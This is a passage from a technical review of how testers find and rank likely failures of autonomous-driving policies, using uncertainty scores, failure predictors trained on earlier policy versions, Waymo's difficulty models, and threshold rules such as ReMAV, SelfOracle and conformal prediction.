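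*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found much weaker signals in planners that work from camera images. On recorded real driving, the paper counted a plan as a collision if it came within one metre of another road user's actual path. It measured each score by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen collision scores higher than a randomly chosen safe case, which would be 50% for a coin flip.

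For a planner called UniAD, the spread of planned endpoints under dropout scored 64%. When enough plans were flagged to catch half of the collisions, 12.9% of the flagged plans were collisions, compared with 8.1% of all plans, so targeted tests would find failures only 1.6 times as often as random ones. In closed-loop simulations of dangerous scenes, the same measure scored 50%, but there were only 14 scenes, and the 95% interval ran from about 41% to 63%. Ensembles of five retrained planners did no better, scoring 60% for UniAD and 63% for a second planner, VAD. A monitor trained on labelled collisions scored about 90% for both planners.

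One likely reason for the conflict is that the two teams measured different kinds of spread. Marvi and colleagues included disagreement about the value of the situation, which should grow when some models expect a collision and others don't. The spread of endpoints also grows when there is no danger, such as when the car could safely stop either five or ten metres before the crossing. Xiong and colleagues' other results fit this explanation. When they counted how many of the five planners predicted that their own plan would hit someone, AUROC rose to 82% for UniAD and 70% for VAD. But the same collision check on a single planner gave 79% and 72%, so most of the signal came from checking for danger rather than from disagreement.

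Uncertainty may be more dependable for comparing whole policies. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) multiplied a model's error on recorded driving by its dropout uncertainty. Across 82 models, this measure had a correlation of 0.69 with closed-loop driving scores, 0.08 more than the best earlier offline measure. Replacing dropout with an ensemble raised the correlation to 0.80. The error is the distance from an expert's action, so the measure needs that action for every state, and a good score reflects accuracy as well as confidence. On longer real-world routes with a radio-controlled car, error alone tracked the driving score better than error weighted by uncertainty.

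### Confident errors and critical states

A low-confidence filter can miss many failures. *Centaur* (2025) reports that its best uncertainty score identified 62.8% of the scenarios in which a planner scored zero on a driving benchmark. In one failure the paper describes, the planner was so confident in its original choice that an attempt to correct it during the drive had no effect.

Searching for low confidence can also produce the opposite error, flagging a state where nothing is at stake, because confidence doesn't measure how much the choice of action matters. Huang and colleagues call a state critical if a few actions are far better than the rest. They identify such states by a large gap between the best and average action value, or by *low* entropy, whereas a search for low confidence selects states with high entropy. Four invented situations show how the criteria differ. The probabilities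 and true values are for braking, coasting and accelerating, in that order.

| Situation | Action probabilities | True action values | Entropy | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 32%, 34%, 34% | 9, 10, 10 | 1.10 | 0.3 |
| Pedestrian steps out, policy brakes | 98%, 1%, 1% | 10, −40, −90 | 0.11 | 50 |
| Pedestrian steps out, policy accelerates | 1%, 1%, 98% | 10, −40, −90 | 0.11 | 50 |
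| Pedestrian steps out, policy wavers | 40%, 30%, 30% | 10, −40, −90 | 1.09 | 50 |

A filter for high entropy and a filter for critical states both select the wavering policy's encounter with the pedestrian. The entropy filter also selects the empty road, while the critical-state filter instead selects the other two encounters with the pedestrian.

Training can make this opposition systematic. In theory, the best policy under the entropy bonus chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), where Q includes future bonuses. With α = 10, the values in the table make the actions almost equally likely on the empty road, but give braking a probability above 99% when the pedestrian steps out. High entropy therefore becomes a more reliable sign of states where mistakes do the least harm as such a policy learns its task better.

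An obvious remedy is to combine confidence with what is at stake, by calculating how much value the policy can expect to lose through its choice:

L(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s, a).

With the true values, L is 0.3 on the empty road, 1.5 when the policy brakes, 45 when it wavers and 98.5 when it accelerates. A tester wants this ranking but doesn't have the true values. Suppose the policy that accelerates has learned the values backwards, with 10 for accelerating and −90 for braking, perhaps because training penalized it for stopping in front of fast traffic. Its entropy, action gap and expected loss are then 0.11, 50 and 1.5, the same as for the policy that brakes, so a tester can't use scores computed from the policy's own probabilities and values to distinguish a well-handled emergency from a fatal mistake.

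Huang and colleagues had people judge a policy by showing them what it does in its critical states. They trained two highway driving policies that crashed at similar rates, once per 700 time steps and once per 640, but the second failed in some simple traffic situations that the first could handle. Sixty participants saw either ten critical states from each policy, randomly chosen states, or a minute of driving, then decided whether they would take control in a series of new situations. Only those who saw the critical states took control significantly more often from the worse policy.

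This kind of review works best when the dangerous state appears on the list with a visibly wrong action. If the policy has not learned that the pedestrian matters, the state may not appear, and the reviewer has to notice that it is missing. In an earlier experiment with the video game Pong, participants' stated trust fell sharply after they saw a wrong action in a critical state, but did not fall significantly when a critical state was missing from the list.

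## Learning failure probability from recorded failures

Confidence scores give only indirect signs of danger. If the records include failures, a model can learn from labelled examples which situations tend to lead to failure. In Xiong and colleagues' comparison, a monitor trained this way identified collisions much better than disagreement between planners did. However, a mature policy fails so rarely that a model has almost no examples of failure to learn from.

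### Borrowing failures from earlier versions

Uesato and colleagues got round this in 2018 by using failures from earlier, weaker versions of the same policy. They trained a failure-probability predictor f(x) to approximate

f*(x) = P(c(x, Z) = 1),

the chance that a run from starting situation x ends in failure. ReMAV scores each moment of a drive, whereas this predictor scores a whole run before it begins.

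In their driving experiment, one car drives alone round a track in TORCS, a racing simulator, and fails if it hits a wall. The situation x is twelve numbers describing the track's shape. A network with four layers of 32 units estimates the probability of failure from these numbers and trains in about five minutes on one graphics processor.

The simulated humanoid experiment shows why the older versions matter. The final controller falls about once in 110,000 episodes, and training it took about 300,000. Running it for another 300,000 episodes would produce about three falls, far too few to learn from. Earlier versions fell much more often, and training had already recorded those falls.

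The predictor therefore has a second input, θ, which identifies the version of the policy. For driving, θ is how far training had progressed, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the humanoid, it also includes the amount of random noise that training added to the actions. The predictor learns from the situation, version and outcome of each recorded run. The tester then sets θ to the final version. Uesato and colleagues left out the start of training, when the policies failed very often, and used the last 150,000 driving episodes.

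They explain the benefit with a simplified case in which the failure probability is a product,

f*(x, θ) = g(x) · h(θ),

where g is the difficulty of the situation and h is the weakness of the version. If an early version fails 100 times as often as the final one, each thousand episodes of its driving contain 100 times as many failures from which to learn g. The value of h for the final version remains hard to estimate, but an error in h multiplies every situation's score by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged.

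### Choosing what to test

Uesato and colleagues draw n situations at random, run the policy only on the one with the highest predicted failure probability f, and repeat with a new batch until the policy fails. They used n = 1,000 for driving and 10,000 for the humanoid. Drawing new batches keeps the search from depending on a single situation, whose high f may simply be the learned predictor's largest error. It also avoids having to find the maximum over all possible tracks, which may be hard. If the predictor were perfect, running the most dangerous situation repeatedly would be the quickest way to find a failure.

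They call this procedure an adversary, but it works as a pre-filter because the predictor isn't updated during the search. They compared it with random testing and with rerunning the situations in which the policy failed during training, most recent first. The table gives the median number of episodes needed to find a first failure, over five policies in each experiment.

| Experiment | Random testing | Rerunning old failures | Predictor |
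|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | No failure found | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 10,000 | 33 |

The driving result varied little between policies. Finding a failure took 3 to 11 episodes with the predictor, against 200 to 2,700 with random testing. In the median case, random search took 2.7 hours and guided search took 1.1 minutes. Including the five minutes of training, guided search was 27 times faster, and its advantage grows with each further failure because the predictor is trained only once.

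Five episodes is close to the best this procedure could do. If a policy fails on one track in 1,000, about 37% of random batches of 1,000 contain no failing track, so even a perfect predictor would need 1.6 runs on average, assuming that the track alone decides the outcome. As expected, larger batches made the search faster. The median rose to 23 episodes with batches of 100, while batches of 10,000 made the search 1.7 times faster than batches of 1,000.

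Rerunning old failures did badly in driving because the policy had trained on deliberately harder tracks, with sharper turns than those in the test. Fewer than 20 of the recorded tracks could have come up in the test, and the final policy drove those without a crash. The predictor still picked out dangerous tracks that were in none of the records, so it must have learned something general about which shapes make a track dangerous.

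However, twelve numbers are a very small description. At the pedestrian crossing, x would have to include the positions and speeds of everyone nearby, the light, and how each person will behave. These experiments don't show how many recorded failures a predictor would need with a description that large.

### Estimating the overall failure rate

A tester who follows the predictor sees about one run in five fail, which is higher than the policy's failure rate across all tracks because the predictor selects situations where failure is likely. Importance weighting corrects for this selection. If p_X(x) is how often a situation x occurs in normal driving and q(x) is how often the tester runs it, each run gets the weight W = p_X(x)/q(x). The estimated failure probability is the average of W · c(x, Z) over all runs. A situation that the tester runs ten times as often as it occurs in normal driving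 gets a weight of one tenth, so the extra runs don't inflate the estimate on average.

Any q gives the right answer on average as long as every situation in which the policy can fail has some chance of being selected, but the choice of q affects precision. Uesato and colleagues prove that the best q is proportional to p_X(x) times the *square root* of the failure probability.

The policy from the first section gives a numerical example of the square root. It does a tenth of its driving at night, and it fails on 1 approach in 1,000 at night and 1 in 100,000 by day.

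| How the tester chooses approaches | Share of tests at night | Weight of a night failure | Weight of a day failure | Runs for equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| By square root of failure probability | 53% | 0.19 | 1.9 | 33% |
| By failure probability itself | 92% | 0.11 | 10.9 | 100% |

Testing in proportion to the failure probability finds failures fastest, but it estimates the failure rate no better than random testing. It leaves so few daytime tests that a single daytime failure, which counts almost eleven times, distorts the estimate. Testing in proportion to the square root of the failure probability takes a third as many runs as random testing. The saving is larger when failures are concentrated in a smaller part of normal driving.

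The tester draws ordinary situations, keeps each with probability √f(x), and runs only the ones kept. Each failure adds 1/√f(x) to a running total. The estimate is that total divided by the number of runs, multiplied by the average of √f over ordinary situations. The tester can compute this average from many predictions, without running any simulations.

Uesato and colleagues counted an estimate as good if it was within a factor of three of the true failure rate, which they measured separately with five million random driving episodes. To get a good estimate 95% of the time, the guided method needed 750 runs and random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, the guided method needed 15,000 runs and random testing needed 510,000. Among the 50 humanoid controllers, most of which never fell in random tests, the one chosen using the guided estimates failed less than a third as often as the one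 chosen by random testing.

They also take the accuracy of the estimates as evidence that the method samples all kinds of failure, since badly undersampling one kind would make the estimates vary wildly. This is true of any kind that contributes much to the total. But a method that never tested a kind of failure responsible for half of all crashes would settle on half the true rate, which is within a factor of three. The guided method also did better at stricter tolerances, which is some evidence that it covers the most common kinds of failure but little evidence that it covers a fault behind 2% of crashes.

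### If the new version fails in new ways

The approach so far depends on the final policy failing in situations similar to those in which earlier versions failed. If the policy has since learned to handle a kind of situation, the tester wastes some runs on it. A new weakness is a much more serious problem, because f is low in the situations that expose it and the tester rarely tries them.

Suppose early versions of the car at the crossing drove slowly and stopped for everyone. Late in training, the policy learns to earn more reward by driving past pedestrians who hesitate. The records contain almost no collisions with hesitant pedestrians, so the predictor scores encounters with them as safe. Importance weighting is still correct on average over a huge number of repetitions, but nearly every individual estimate will be too low, and a very rare one will be far too high.

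The humanoid results weakly suggest that this can happen. Of the 50 saved versions, some later ones fell more often than earlier ones, which would not have happened if each version had merely lost some of the weaknesses of the one before. The later versions may still have fallen in familiar ways.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge the problem and offer some protection. Because the predictor learns from weaker versions, they expect it to overestimate failure probabilities. Overestimation helps only if it raises the lowest scores relative to the others, since doubling every score changes neither the ranking nor the choice of tests. For the humanoid, they also used a network that compares each new situation with recorded ones and gives a higher failure probability when nothing similar is on record. This is closer to what a tester needs, and ReMAV's discriminator doesn't do it. Their last safeguard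 is to run random tests alongside the guided ones and use the random estimate if the random tests find at least several failures. This requires at most twice as much testing as random testing alone.

### Waymo's models of difficulty

A company with a fleet can also get failures from simulation. Its engineers constantly run new planners on situations its cars have recorded, and some of those runs end in failure. In 2022, researchers at Waymo described two models trained on such outcomes.

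In *Hierarchical Model-Based Imitation Learning for Planning in Autonomous Driving* (2022), Bronstein, Palatucci and colleagues built a "challenge classifier". They simulated a planner on recorded driving, and people marked when realistic collisions or close calls occurred. Moments within three seconds of these events were positive examples, and all others were negative. Of 145,000 simulated trajectories, 5,600 contained such an event.

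The human check matters because a planner may drive differently from the car that made the recording. If the planner brakes where the recorded car kept going, the vehicle behind follows its recorded path and drives into the planner's car. The same paper reports that, on crowded scenes with unfamiliar routes, the best planner collided in 14.1% of runs when the other road users followed their recordings, but in 7.3% when a learned model controlled eight of the nearest ones and let them react. A predictor trained on collisions that no human had checked would partly learn where replay is unrealistic.

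The researchers then sorted their test scenes by predicted challenge. Every planner they tried succeeded less often on the more challenging scenes. Replayed recordings of expert driving also succeeded less often on these scenes, which suggests that the classifier had learned something about the scenes themselves.

*Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) trains a difficulty model to estimate how likely a ten-second recording is to produce a collision or near miss when a planner drives it in simulation. The training data came from several planners in several regions, so that the quirks of any one planner would largely average out. The model's input is two overhead pictures, one of the recorded car's path and one of the road and everyone else's movements, which a separate network compresses into a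 list of numbers. The input includes no description of the planner.

The model trained on 5,600 positive and 80,000 negative examples. The researchers had discarded all but a tiny fraction of the negatives, so collisions and near misses were far more common in the training data than in simulation, and the model's scores aren't probabilities. Suppose they had kept one negative in 1,000. The odds of a collision in the training data would then be 1,000 times the real odds, and an ideal model would reproduce the inflated odds. A score of 0.5 would mean a real probability of about 0.1%, and a score of 0.9 would mean about 0.9%. The researchers left the scores uncalibrated because fitting them to such a low real rate is numerically unstable. They divided the recordings into ten equal groups from easiest to hardest. The groups depend only on the ranking, which doesn't change when negatives are discarded.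 However, some of their training mixes also used the scores themselves to weight the groups.

To test whether difficulty carries over to a new planner, they trained one by imitation on more than 14,000 hours of driving, recorded more than six months after the difficulty model's data. The new planner's collision rate still rose clearly from the easiest group to the hardest, even though they never adjusted the difficulty model to it. The rates of leaving the road and of departing from the planned route also tended to rise, although the difficulty model had learned only from collisions and near misses. This is good evidence for pre-filtering with old failures, at least when the new planner drives the same kind of roads.

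The researchers also used the scores to choose training data. They tested the resulting planners on 20,000 randomly chosen recordings.

| Training data | Collisions | Route departures | Any failure | Distance covered, relative to the recorded car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.46% | 1.38% | 3.33% | 81.2% |
| A random tenth | 1.50% | 1.34% | 3.28% | 81.1% |
| The easiest tenth | 4.15% | 1.14% | 5.91% | 81.9% |
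| The hardest tenth | 1.23% | 1.33% | 3.10% | 78.0% |
| A tenth, shifting from an even mix towards hard cases | 1.25% | 1.19% | 2.92% | 80.5% |

Training on a random tenth of the data worked as well as training on all of it, so most of the extra data did not improve the planner. Training on the hardest tenth cut collisions by about 16%, but the planner covered less distance and did no better, and sometimes worse, on easy recordings. The 15% fewer collisions and 14% better route adherence claimed in the paper's abstract match the schedule that shifts gradually towards hard cases. Training on the hardest tenth alone reduced route departures by only about 4%, well within the statistical error. Training on the hardest hundredth raised the overall failure rate to 3.66%.

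The difficulty model may contribute less to the gains than it seems to. In a sample of recordings the researchers reviewed, Waymo's car was the only moving road user in about half, and in another quarter the others were mostly too far away to matter. The researchers concede that a simple rule for removing empty scenes might replace the model. They didn't test such a rule, so it isn't clear how much better a learned score would be.

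### Difficulty for any driver and weakness of one policy

A difficulty model finds situations that are hard for planners in general. A tester wants those in which one particular policy fails. The distinction becomes precise if Uesato and colleagues' product is written as a sum with one more term:

log f*(x, θ) = log g(x) + log h(θ) + m(x, θ).

The first term is how difficult the situation is for any driver, and the second is how weak the policy is overall. The third, m, is how much worse or better the policy does in this situation than the first two terms predict. If m is always zero, every policy has the same ranking of dangerous situations, and a tester needs only a general model of difficulty. The further m is from zero, the less accurate that model is for this policy in this situation.

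Three invented situations show what is at stake.

| Situation | Failure rate of earlier planners | Failure rate of the policy under test |
|---|---|---|
| Child runs out from behind a parked van | 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 |
| Pedestrian crosses normally against a low sun | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Empty road in daylight | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A model trained on the earlier planners' failures would reasonably direct testing to the scenarios with the child and the van, where the policy does fail. But it would rank the low-sun scenario close to the empty road, even though the policy fails in low sun 200 times as often as the earlier planners did. This is also the fault engineers are most likely to be able to fix, since the earlier planners handled low sun well.

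How large m is in practice depends on where the failures came from. *Continual Driving Policy Optimization with Closed-Loop Individualized Curricula* (Niu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme case. It uses a library of 65,494 simulated highway scenarios in which one to four other vehicles try to hit the car. The car for which the scenarios were generated had an accident in 81% of them, but an untrained car, which mostly just drove along, had one in only 38%. So more than half of the original failures didn't carry over, even to a car with no skill at avoiding accidents. Niu and colleagues suspect that the scenarios had become too closely fitted to the first car. Waymo's difficulty labels carried over much better, probably in part because they came from ordinary recorded traffic, which nobody had shaped around a particular planner's mistakes.

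Niu and colleagues' method, closed-loop individualized curricula, relearns the difficulty of the library for each new version of the policy:

1. Run the current policy on 4,096 scenarios chosen at random.
2. Train a predictor on which of those runs ended in an accident.
3. Use the predictor to score all 65,494 scenarios.
4. Draw 128 scenarios, favouring those with high scores, and train the policy on them.
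5. Start again with the improved policy.

In a separate check, a predictor trained on 4,096 outcomes was correct on about 88% of the remaining scenarios, while always guessing the more common outcome would have been correct on about 62%. After ten rounds, the policy succeeded in 79.8% of the scenarios in the library, compared with 75.4% when trained on random scenarios and 77.5% when trained only on scenarios it had just failed.

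In the experiment most useful to a tester, the researchers deliberately made a trained car less responsive to vehicles ahead on its left. Of the scenarios the method then selected, 27.9% had a vehicle in that position, compared with 17.2% for the unmodified car. The predictor therefore detected a weakness specific to one policy from only the outcomes of that policy's runs. However, the shift was modest, and an engineer who didn't already know about the fault might not have noticed it.

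The method also needs plenty of failures from the current policy. At a 38% accident rate, 4,096 runs produce over 1,500 accidents. A policy that fails once in 10,000 runs would probably produce none in that many runs, so the predictor would have no failures to learn from. Other planners can supply plenty of failures, but these may miss the weaknesses of the policy under test. The policy's own failures are the most relevant but also the scarcest. Failures from earlier versions of the policy, which Uesato and colleagues used, fall somewhere in between.

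Combining the sources looks sensible, and one result from Waymo's difficulty study supports it. Bronstein and colleagues also adjusted the training mix as the planner learned, drawing more from whichever difficulty groups it was currently handling worst. One version had the lowest collision rate, 1.06%, but it was the best of about a dozen settings, so some of its advantage may be luck.

### Collecting a policy's own failures

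Recent work has tended to look for failures in the current policy's output. In the September preprint *RefineDrive*, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) started with a model that plans the car's path for the next four seconds from a front camera image and the car's recent movement. They ran the model on its training scenes and executed each planned path in NAVSIM, a driving benchmark in which other road users repeat their recorded movements. They kept every plan that caused an at-fault collision or left the drivable area.

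For each failure, a program reads the cause from the simulator: when the collision happened, what the car hit and where it was, or on which side the car left the road. The program then searches a bank of human driving for the path closest to the failed one that would be safe in that scene. This produced 32,650 pairs of failures and corrections. Sun and colleagues trained the model to produce the diagnosis and the correction when given the failed plan.

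Training on the pairs raised the model's overall score from 87.7 to 88.6 out of 100, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 91.7. Reinforcement learning without the pairs reached 91.2, so the recorded failures added half a point to the final result. They mainly made driving safer, but reduced progress somewhat.

RefineDrive doesn't train a failure predictor, but it produces the records that one would need. The original model left the drivable area in about 4% of test scenes, which provides enough failures to learn from without adding failures from weaker versions. But the 32,650 pairs would be a biased sample. Sun and colleagues discard a collision if they can't locate the other object in the current front camera image, so a predictor trained on the pairs would have few examples of the car being hit from the side or moving into someone beside it. Training on the outcomes of all the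 planned paths, including the successful ones, would be better.

Operators have begun to describe similar searches in their own fleets. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system called the Critic. Large "teacher" models analyse driving behaviour and generate training signals for "student" models, which then search driving logs for interesting or problematic scenarios. In August, Waymo (2026) said the Critic detects undesirable driving both in simulation and on the road.

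The logs contain the actions of Waymo's own policy, so this search can in principle find weaknesses that a general difficulty score would miss. It can also flag bad driving that ended harmlessly, which a model trained only on collisions might overlook. How well it does this is harder to judge, because Waymo is describing its own product. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) presents the 2025 account as an attempt to build trust after several incidents in which pets died. The accounts are good evidence that a large operator mines its logs with learned models, but they don't show what share of the policy's failures those models catch.

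## Setting the threshold

A score ranks the recorded states, but the tester has to decide how far down the ranking to test. That choice determines the number of tests and which failures they can't find. ReMAV bases the choice on how unusual a score is. Other methods base it on an acceptable false alarm rate, a test budget or an estimated chance of failure.

### Two standard deviations below the mean

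In ReMAV, Sharif and Marijan flag a state when its score falls below

β = μ − 2σ,

where μ is the mean score in normal driving and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. They compute β separately for each scenario. Because the score is log D − log(1 − D), each threshold corresponds to a discriminator output of D = 1/(1 + e^(−β)).

| Scenario | Threshold β | Discriminator output at the threshold |
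|---|---|---|
| Straight road | −12.05 | 0.000006 |
| Pedestrian crossing | −3.847 | 0.021 |
| Three-way intersection | −10.92 | 0.00002 |

These thresholds are very different. A state with D = 0.001 scores about −6.9, so ReMAV flags it at the pedestrian crossing but not in the other two scenarios. Separate thresholds make sense if the scale of the scores differs between scenarios. But with them, ReMAV also flags states on the straight road, where the undisturbed policy never crashed or left the road.

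Sharif and Marijan justify the rule by saying that about 95% of the data lie within two standard deviations of the mean, whether the distribution is normal or skewed. This is right for a normal distribution, which has about 2.3% of its values below β. It isn't right in general. By Cantelli's inequality, the share of any distribution that lies at least k standard deviations below its mean is at most

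1/(1 + k²),

or 20% for k = 2. The share reaches 20% when a fifth of the states score exactly two standard deviations below the mean and the rest score half a standard deviation above it. It can also be zero. An exponential distribution, which has a long tail of high values, has its lowest value only one standard deviation below the mean. Its mirror image, with a long tail of low values, has 5% of its values below β.

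Sharif and Marijan describe the pedestrian scores as close to normal and the other two sets as skewed. In their tests, ReMAV disturbed 9.8% of states on average, about four times the share expected if the scores were normally distributed. However, earlier disturbances may have lowered some of the later scores.

Low scores also increase σ, which lowers the threshold further, so the rule can fail where trouble is common. Suppose that 5% of the states at an intersection score −10, because the policy is in trouble there, and the rest score 0. Then β is about −4.9, and the rule flags all the troubled states. If a quarter of the states score −10, β falls to about −11.2 and the rule flags none of them.

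The rule calculates these thresholds without using any failures, although the abstract describes them as a way to find "the probability of failure events". It sets how unusual a state must be, relative to the other states in its scenario, to be flagged. If engineers made the policy ten times safer and recomputed β, the rule could flag as many states as before.

### Choosing a false alarm rate

A tester can instead choose an acceptable false alarm rate and work back to the threshold. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, did this in SelfOracle, a monitor meant to warn a car while it drives. They evaluated it on recorded images, so the same calculation can serve as a pre-filter. It has four steps:

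1. Train an autoencoder on camera images from normal driving. This network compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from the code. It should rebuild familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly.
2. Compute the reconstruction error of each normal image, which is the average squared difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones.
3. Fit a Gamma distribution to these errors.
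4. Choose a false alarm rate ε and set the threshold θ at the error that the fitted distribution exceeds with probability ε. In symbols, θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε), where F(e) is the probability of an error no larger than e.

While the car drives, SelfOracle averages the errors of the last few images and raises an alarm if the average exceeds θ. The averaging keeps a single odd image from causing an alarm.

The Gamma distribution suits reconstruction errors because it covers only positive values and can have a long tail of high ones. It also has a theoretical basis, since the average of the squared pixel errors approximately follows a Gamma distribution if the error in each pixel is normally distributed around zero. In Stocco and colleagues' worked example, the fit has a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, which implies a mean error of 0.038. θ is then about 0.056 for a false alarm rate of 5% and about 0.065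 for a rate of 1%. A threshold two standard deviations above the mean would be 0.058, and about 3.4% of errors from normal driving would exceed it.

Stocco and colleagues tested SelfOracle on three steering networks in the Udacity driving simulator. The networks drove three tracks in normal conditions and then in changing light, rain, snow, fog and combinations of these. A failure was a collision or a departure from the road. An alarm counted as correct if it came within a three-second window that ended at least four seconds before the failure. These are the results for a variational autoencoder, one of the two best versions:

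| Chosen false alarm rate | Failures predicted | False alarms in normal conditions | False alarms in altered conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77.0% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| 1% | 55.9% | 0.2% | 5.2% |

In the paper's introduction, Stocco and colleagues make the stronger claim that SelfOracle anticipates 77% of failures up to six seconds ahead with a false alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions. The results table doesn't contain that combination. The 77% belongs to the 5% setting, and the six seconds come from a separate analysis, in which requiring earlier warnings made the predictions only slightly worse. Stocco and colleagues urge caution about this last result because the simulated conditions worsened gradually and so gave early signs of trouble.

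The chosen 5% rate applies to the error of one image, while the 4.6% rate measured in normal conditions applies to a three-second window of averaged errors. Averaging makes high values rarer, but a window of about 30 images gives more chances for one to occur. The two rates may be close at the 5% setting only because these effects happen to cancel there. At the 1% setting, the measured rate was only a fifth of the chosen one.

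SelfOracle's score also does not depend on what the policy does. An image of the pedestrian crossing gets the same score whether the policy brakes or accelerates. The monitor can predict failures caused by unfamiliar scenery, but it cannot directly detect a policy that drives badly in familiar surroundings.

### SelfOracle in later tests

Later tests confirmed this weakness. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, used the same simulator and the same kind of Gamma threshold on 265 failures. They looked for alarms one, two and three seconds before each failure. These are the averages for SelfOracle at the 1% setting, where recall is the share of failures that the monitor predicts and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct:

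| Cause of the failures | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme light or weather | 95% | 72% |
| Milder rain, fog or snow | 84% | 44% |
| Faulty steering network in sunshine | 57% | 65% |
| All three | 79% | 60% |

With faulty networks, recall fell from 82% one second before the failure to 41% three seconds before it. Since the scenery was normal, the late alarms may have come mainly from the strange view as the car drifted towards the edge of the road.

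Disagreement among five steering networks did better overall, with 94% recall and 78% precision at a stricter false alarm setting of 0.1%. However, Grewal and colleagues reported each method at the setting that worked best on these same failures. A tester must choose a threshold before knowing where the failures are, so all these figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

Setting thresholds was harder on a physical vehicle. *MarMot* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023) tested several monitors on a small rover that followed a track marked with coloured tape. For some monitors, the scores from normal driving didn't fit any known distribution, so a Gamma-style calculation was impossible. *MarMot* instead set each threshold at 1.1 times the highest score from seven normal laps.

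With that threshold, SelfOracle's variational autoencoder raised no false alarms in 65 other normal laps, but it caught only 9–10% of the failures caused by corrupted images or changes to the track and none of those caused by faulty networks. On simulated driving, it caught 100% and 79% of the corresponding failures, with a false alarm rate of 17%.

The autoencoder raised few alarms in the rover tests, and a lower threshold would not have improved the results, because its score did not reliably rank failed runs above normal ones. The AUROC, the chance that a failed run scores higher than a normal one, ranged from 26% to 52% across the tests. In most of the tests, failed runs tended to score lower than successful laps.

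Researchers still use SelfOracle as a baseline. In *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), which studies monitors for driving models that write out their reasoning, a simple autoencoder from SelfOracle flagged 3 of 9 unsafe trajectories and 16 of 91 safe ones. About 16% of the flagged trajectories were therefore unsafe, compared with 9% of all trajectories, though nine unsafe cases are too few for a firm conclusion. *EvoEye* (2026) adapts the method to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, by scoring the messages between software modules instead of camera images. It still sets thresholds to target false alarm rates of 1% and 5%.

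### Conformal thresholds

When scores fit no known distribution, a tester can use conformal prediction, which makes no assumption about the distribution's shape. Suppose a tester has n recordings of normal runs and a score that rises with suspicion. (For a score like ReMAV's, reverse the sign.) The tester takes the highest score in each run and sorts these n values from lowest to highest. The threshold is the value in position

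k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where α is the acceptable false alarm rate and the brackets mean rounding up. The chance that a new normal run exceeds the threshold is then at most α.

To prove this, suppose the new run is like the others. Its highest score is then equally likely to fall in any of the n + 1 positions among theirs. Of these positions, n + 1 − k lie above the threshold, which is at most a share α of the total. With 99 runs and α = 5%, the threshold is the 95th value, and 5 of the 100 positions lie above it.

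The formula also gives the number of runs a tester needs. With ReMAV's 20 scoring episodes per scenario, the lowest false alarm rate a threshold could support is 1 in 21, or 4.8%. A rate of 1% requires at least 99 runs. Even then, 1% is an average over the possible sets of recordings, and the threshold from any one set may be too strict or too lax.

*Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, takes the quantile of its n calibration runs without the correction for the extra run, so it treats its error level as approximate. The difference shrinks as the number of runs grows. With 20 runs and α = 5%, the uncorrected rule picks the 19th value, so the expected false alarm rate is 2 in 21, or 9.5%.

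The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new runs is equally likely. Consecutive images from one drive violate this because neighbouring images resemble each other. Treating each run as a single observation removes that problem but not the effect of changed conditions. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), a study of a two-armed robot, lists changes in the environment, operator behaviour, hardware wear and sensor drift as reasons the guarantee doesn't strictly hold in deployment. A car faces all of these, as well as new roads and software updates.

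In *RESCUE* (2026), a robot monitor with a threshold set for 5% false alarms on validation data produced 26.5% in use, although the monitor still ranked failures well. If a pre-filter behaved this way on new logs, it would produce about five times as many needless tests as planned. The tester could keep the score and reset the threshold using more recent runs.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) sets a conformal threshold using the highest score from each successful run, as described above, and calls this simple but conservative. If scores normally peak during one difficult movement, a constant threshold has to clear that peak, which makes it too lax for the rest of the task. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) therefore varies the conformal threshold over the course of a robot's run. For a car approaching the pedestrian crossing, the threshold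 should probably vary with distance to the crossing rather than time, since cars approach at different speeds.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) sets one threshold per task so that 90% of calibration runs stay below it. ReMAV also uses separate thresholds, but here the tester directly chooses the share of runs to flag. In driving, *Hierarchical Spatio-Temporal Attention Network with Adaptive Risk-Aware Decision for Forward Collision Warning* (2025) applies conformal prediction at an earlier stage, to give each forecast of where other vehicles will go a margin of error. It then uses a separate warning threshold that adapts to the driving context.

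A bound on false alarms does not limit missed failures. Random scores would satisfy the 5% guarantee but catch only about 5% of failures. To limit misses, the tester has to calibrate on failures, as *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) does with recordings in which a robot spilled something. Suppose a tester has nine recorded failures and flags every run that scores at least as high as the lowest of them. The chance of missing a new failure is then at most 10%, provided the new failure is exchangeable with the nine old ones. Failures from earlier versions of a policy may not meet that condition. The guarantee also does not limit how many harmless runs the tester has to flag.

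### Cutting the list to fit the budget

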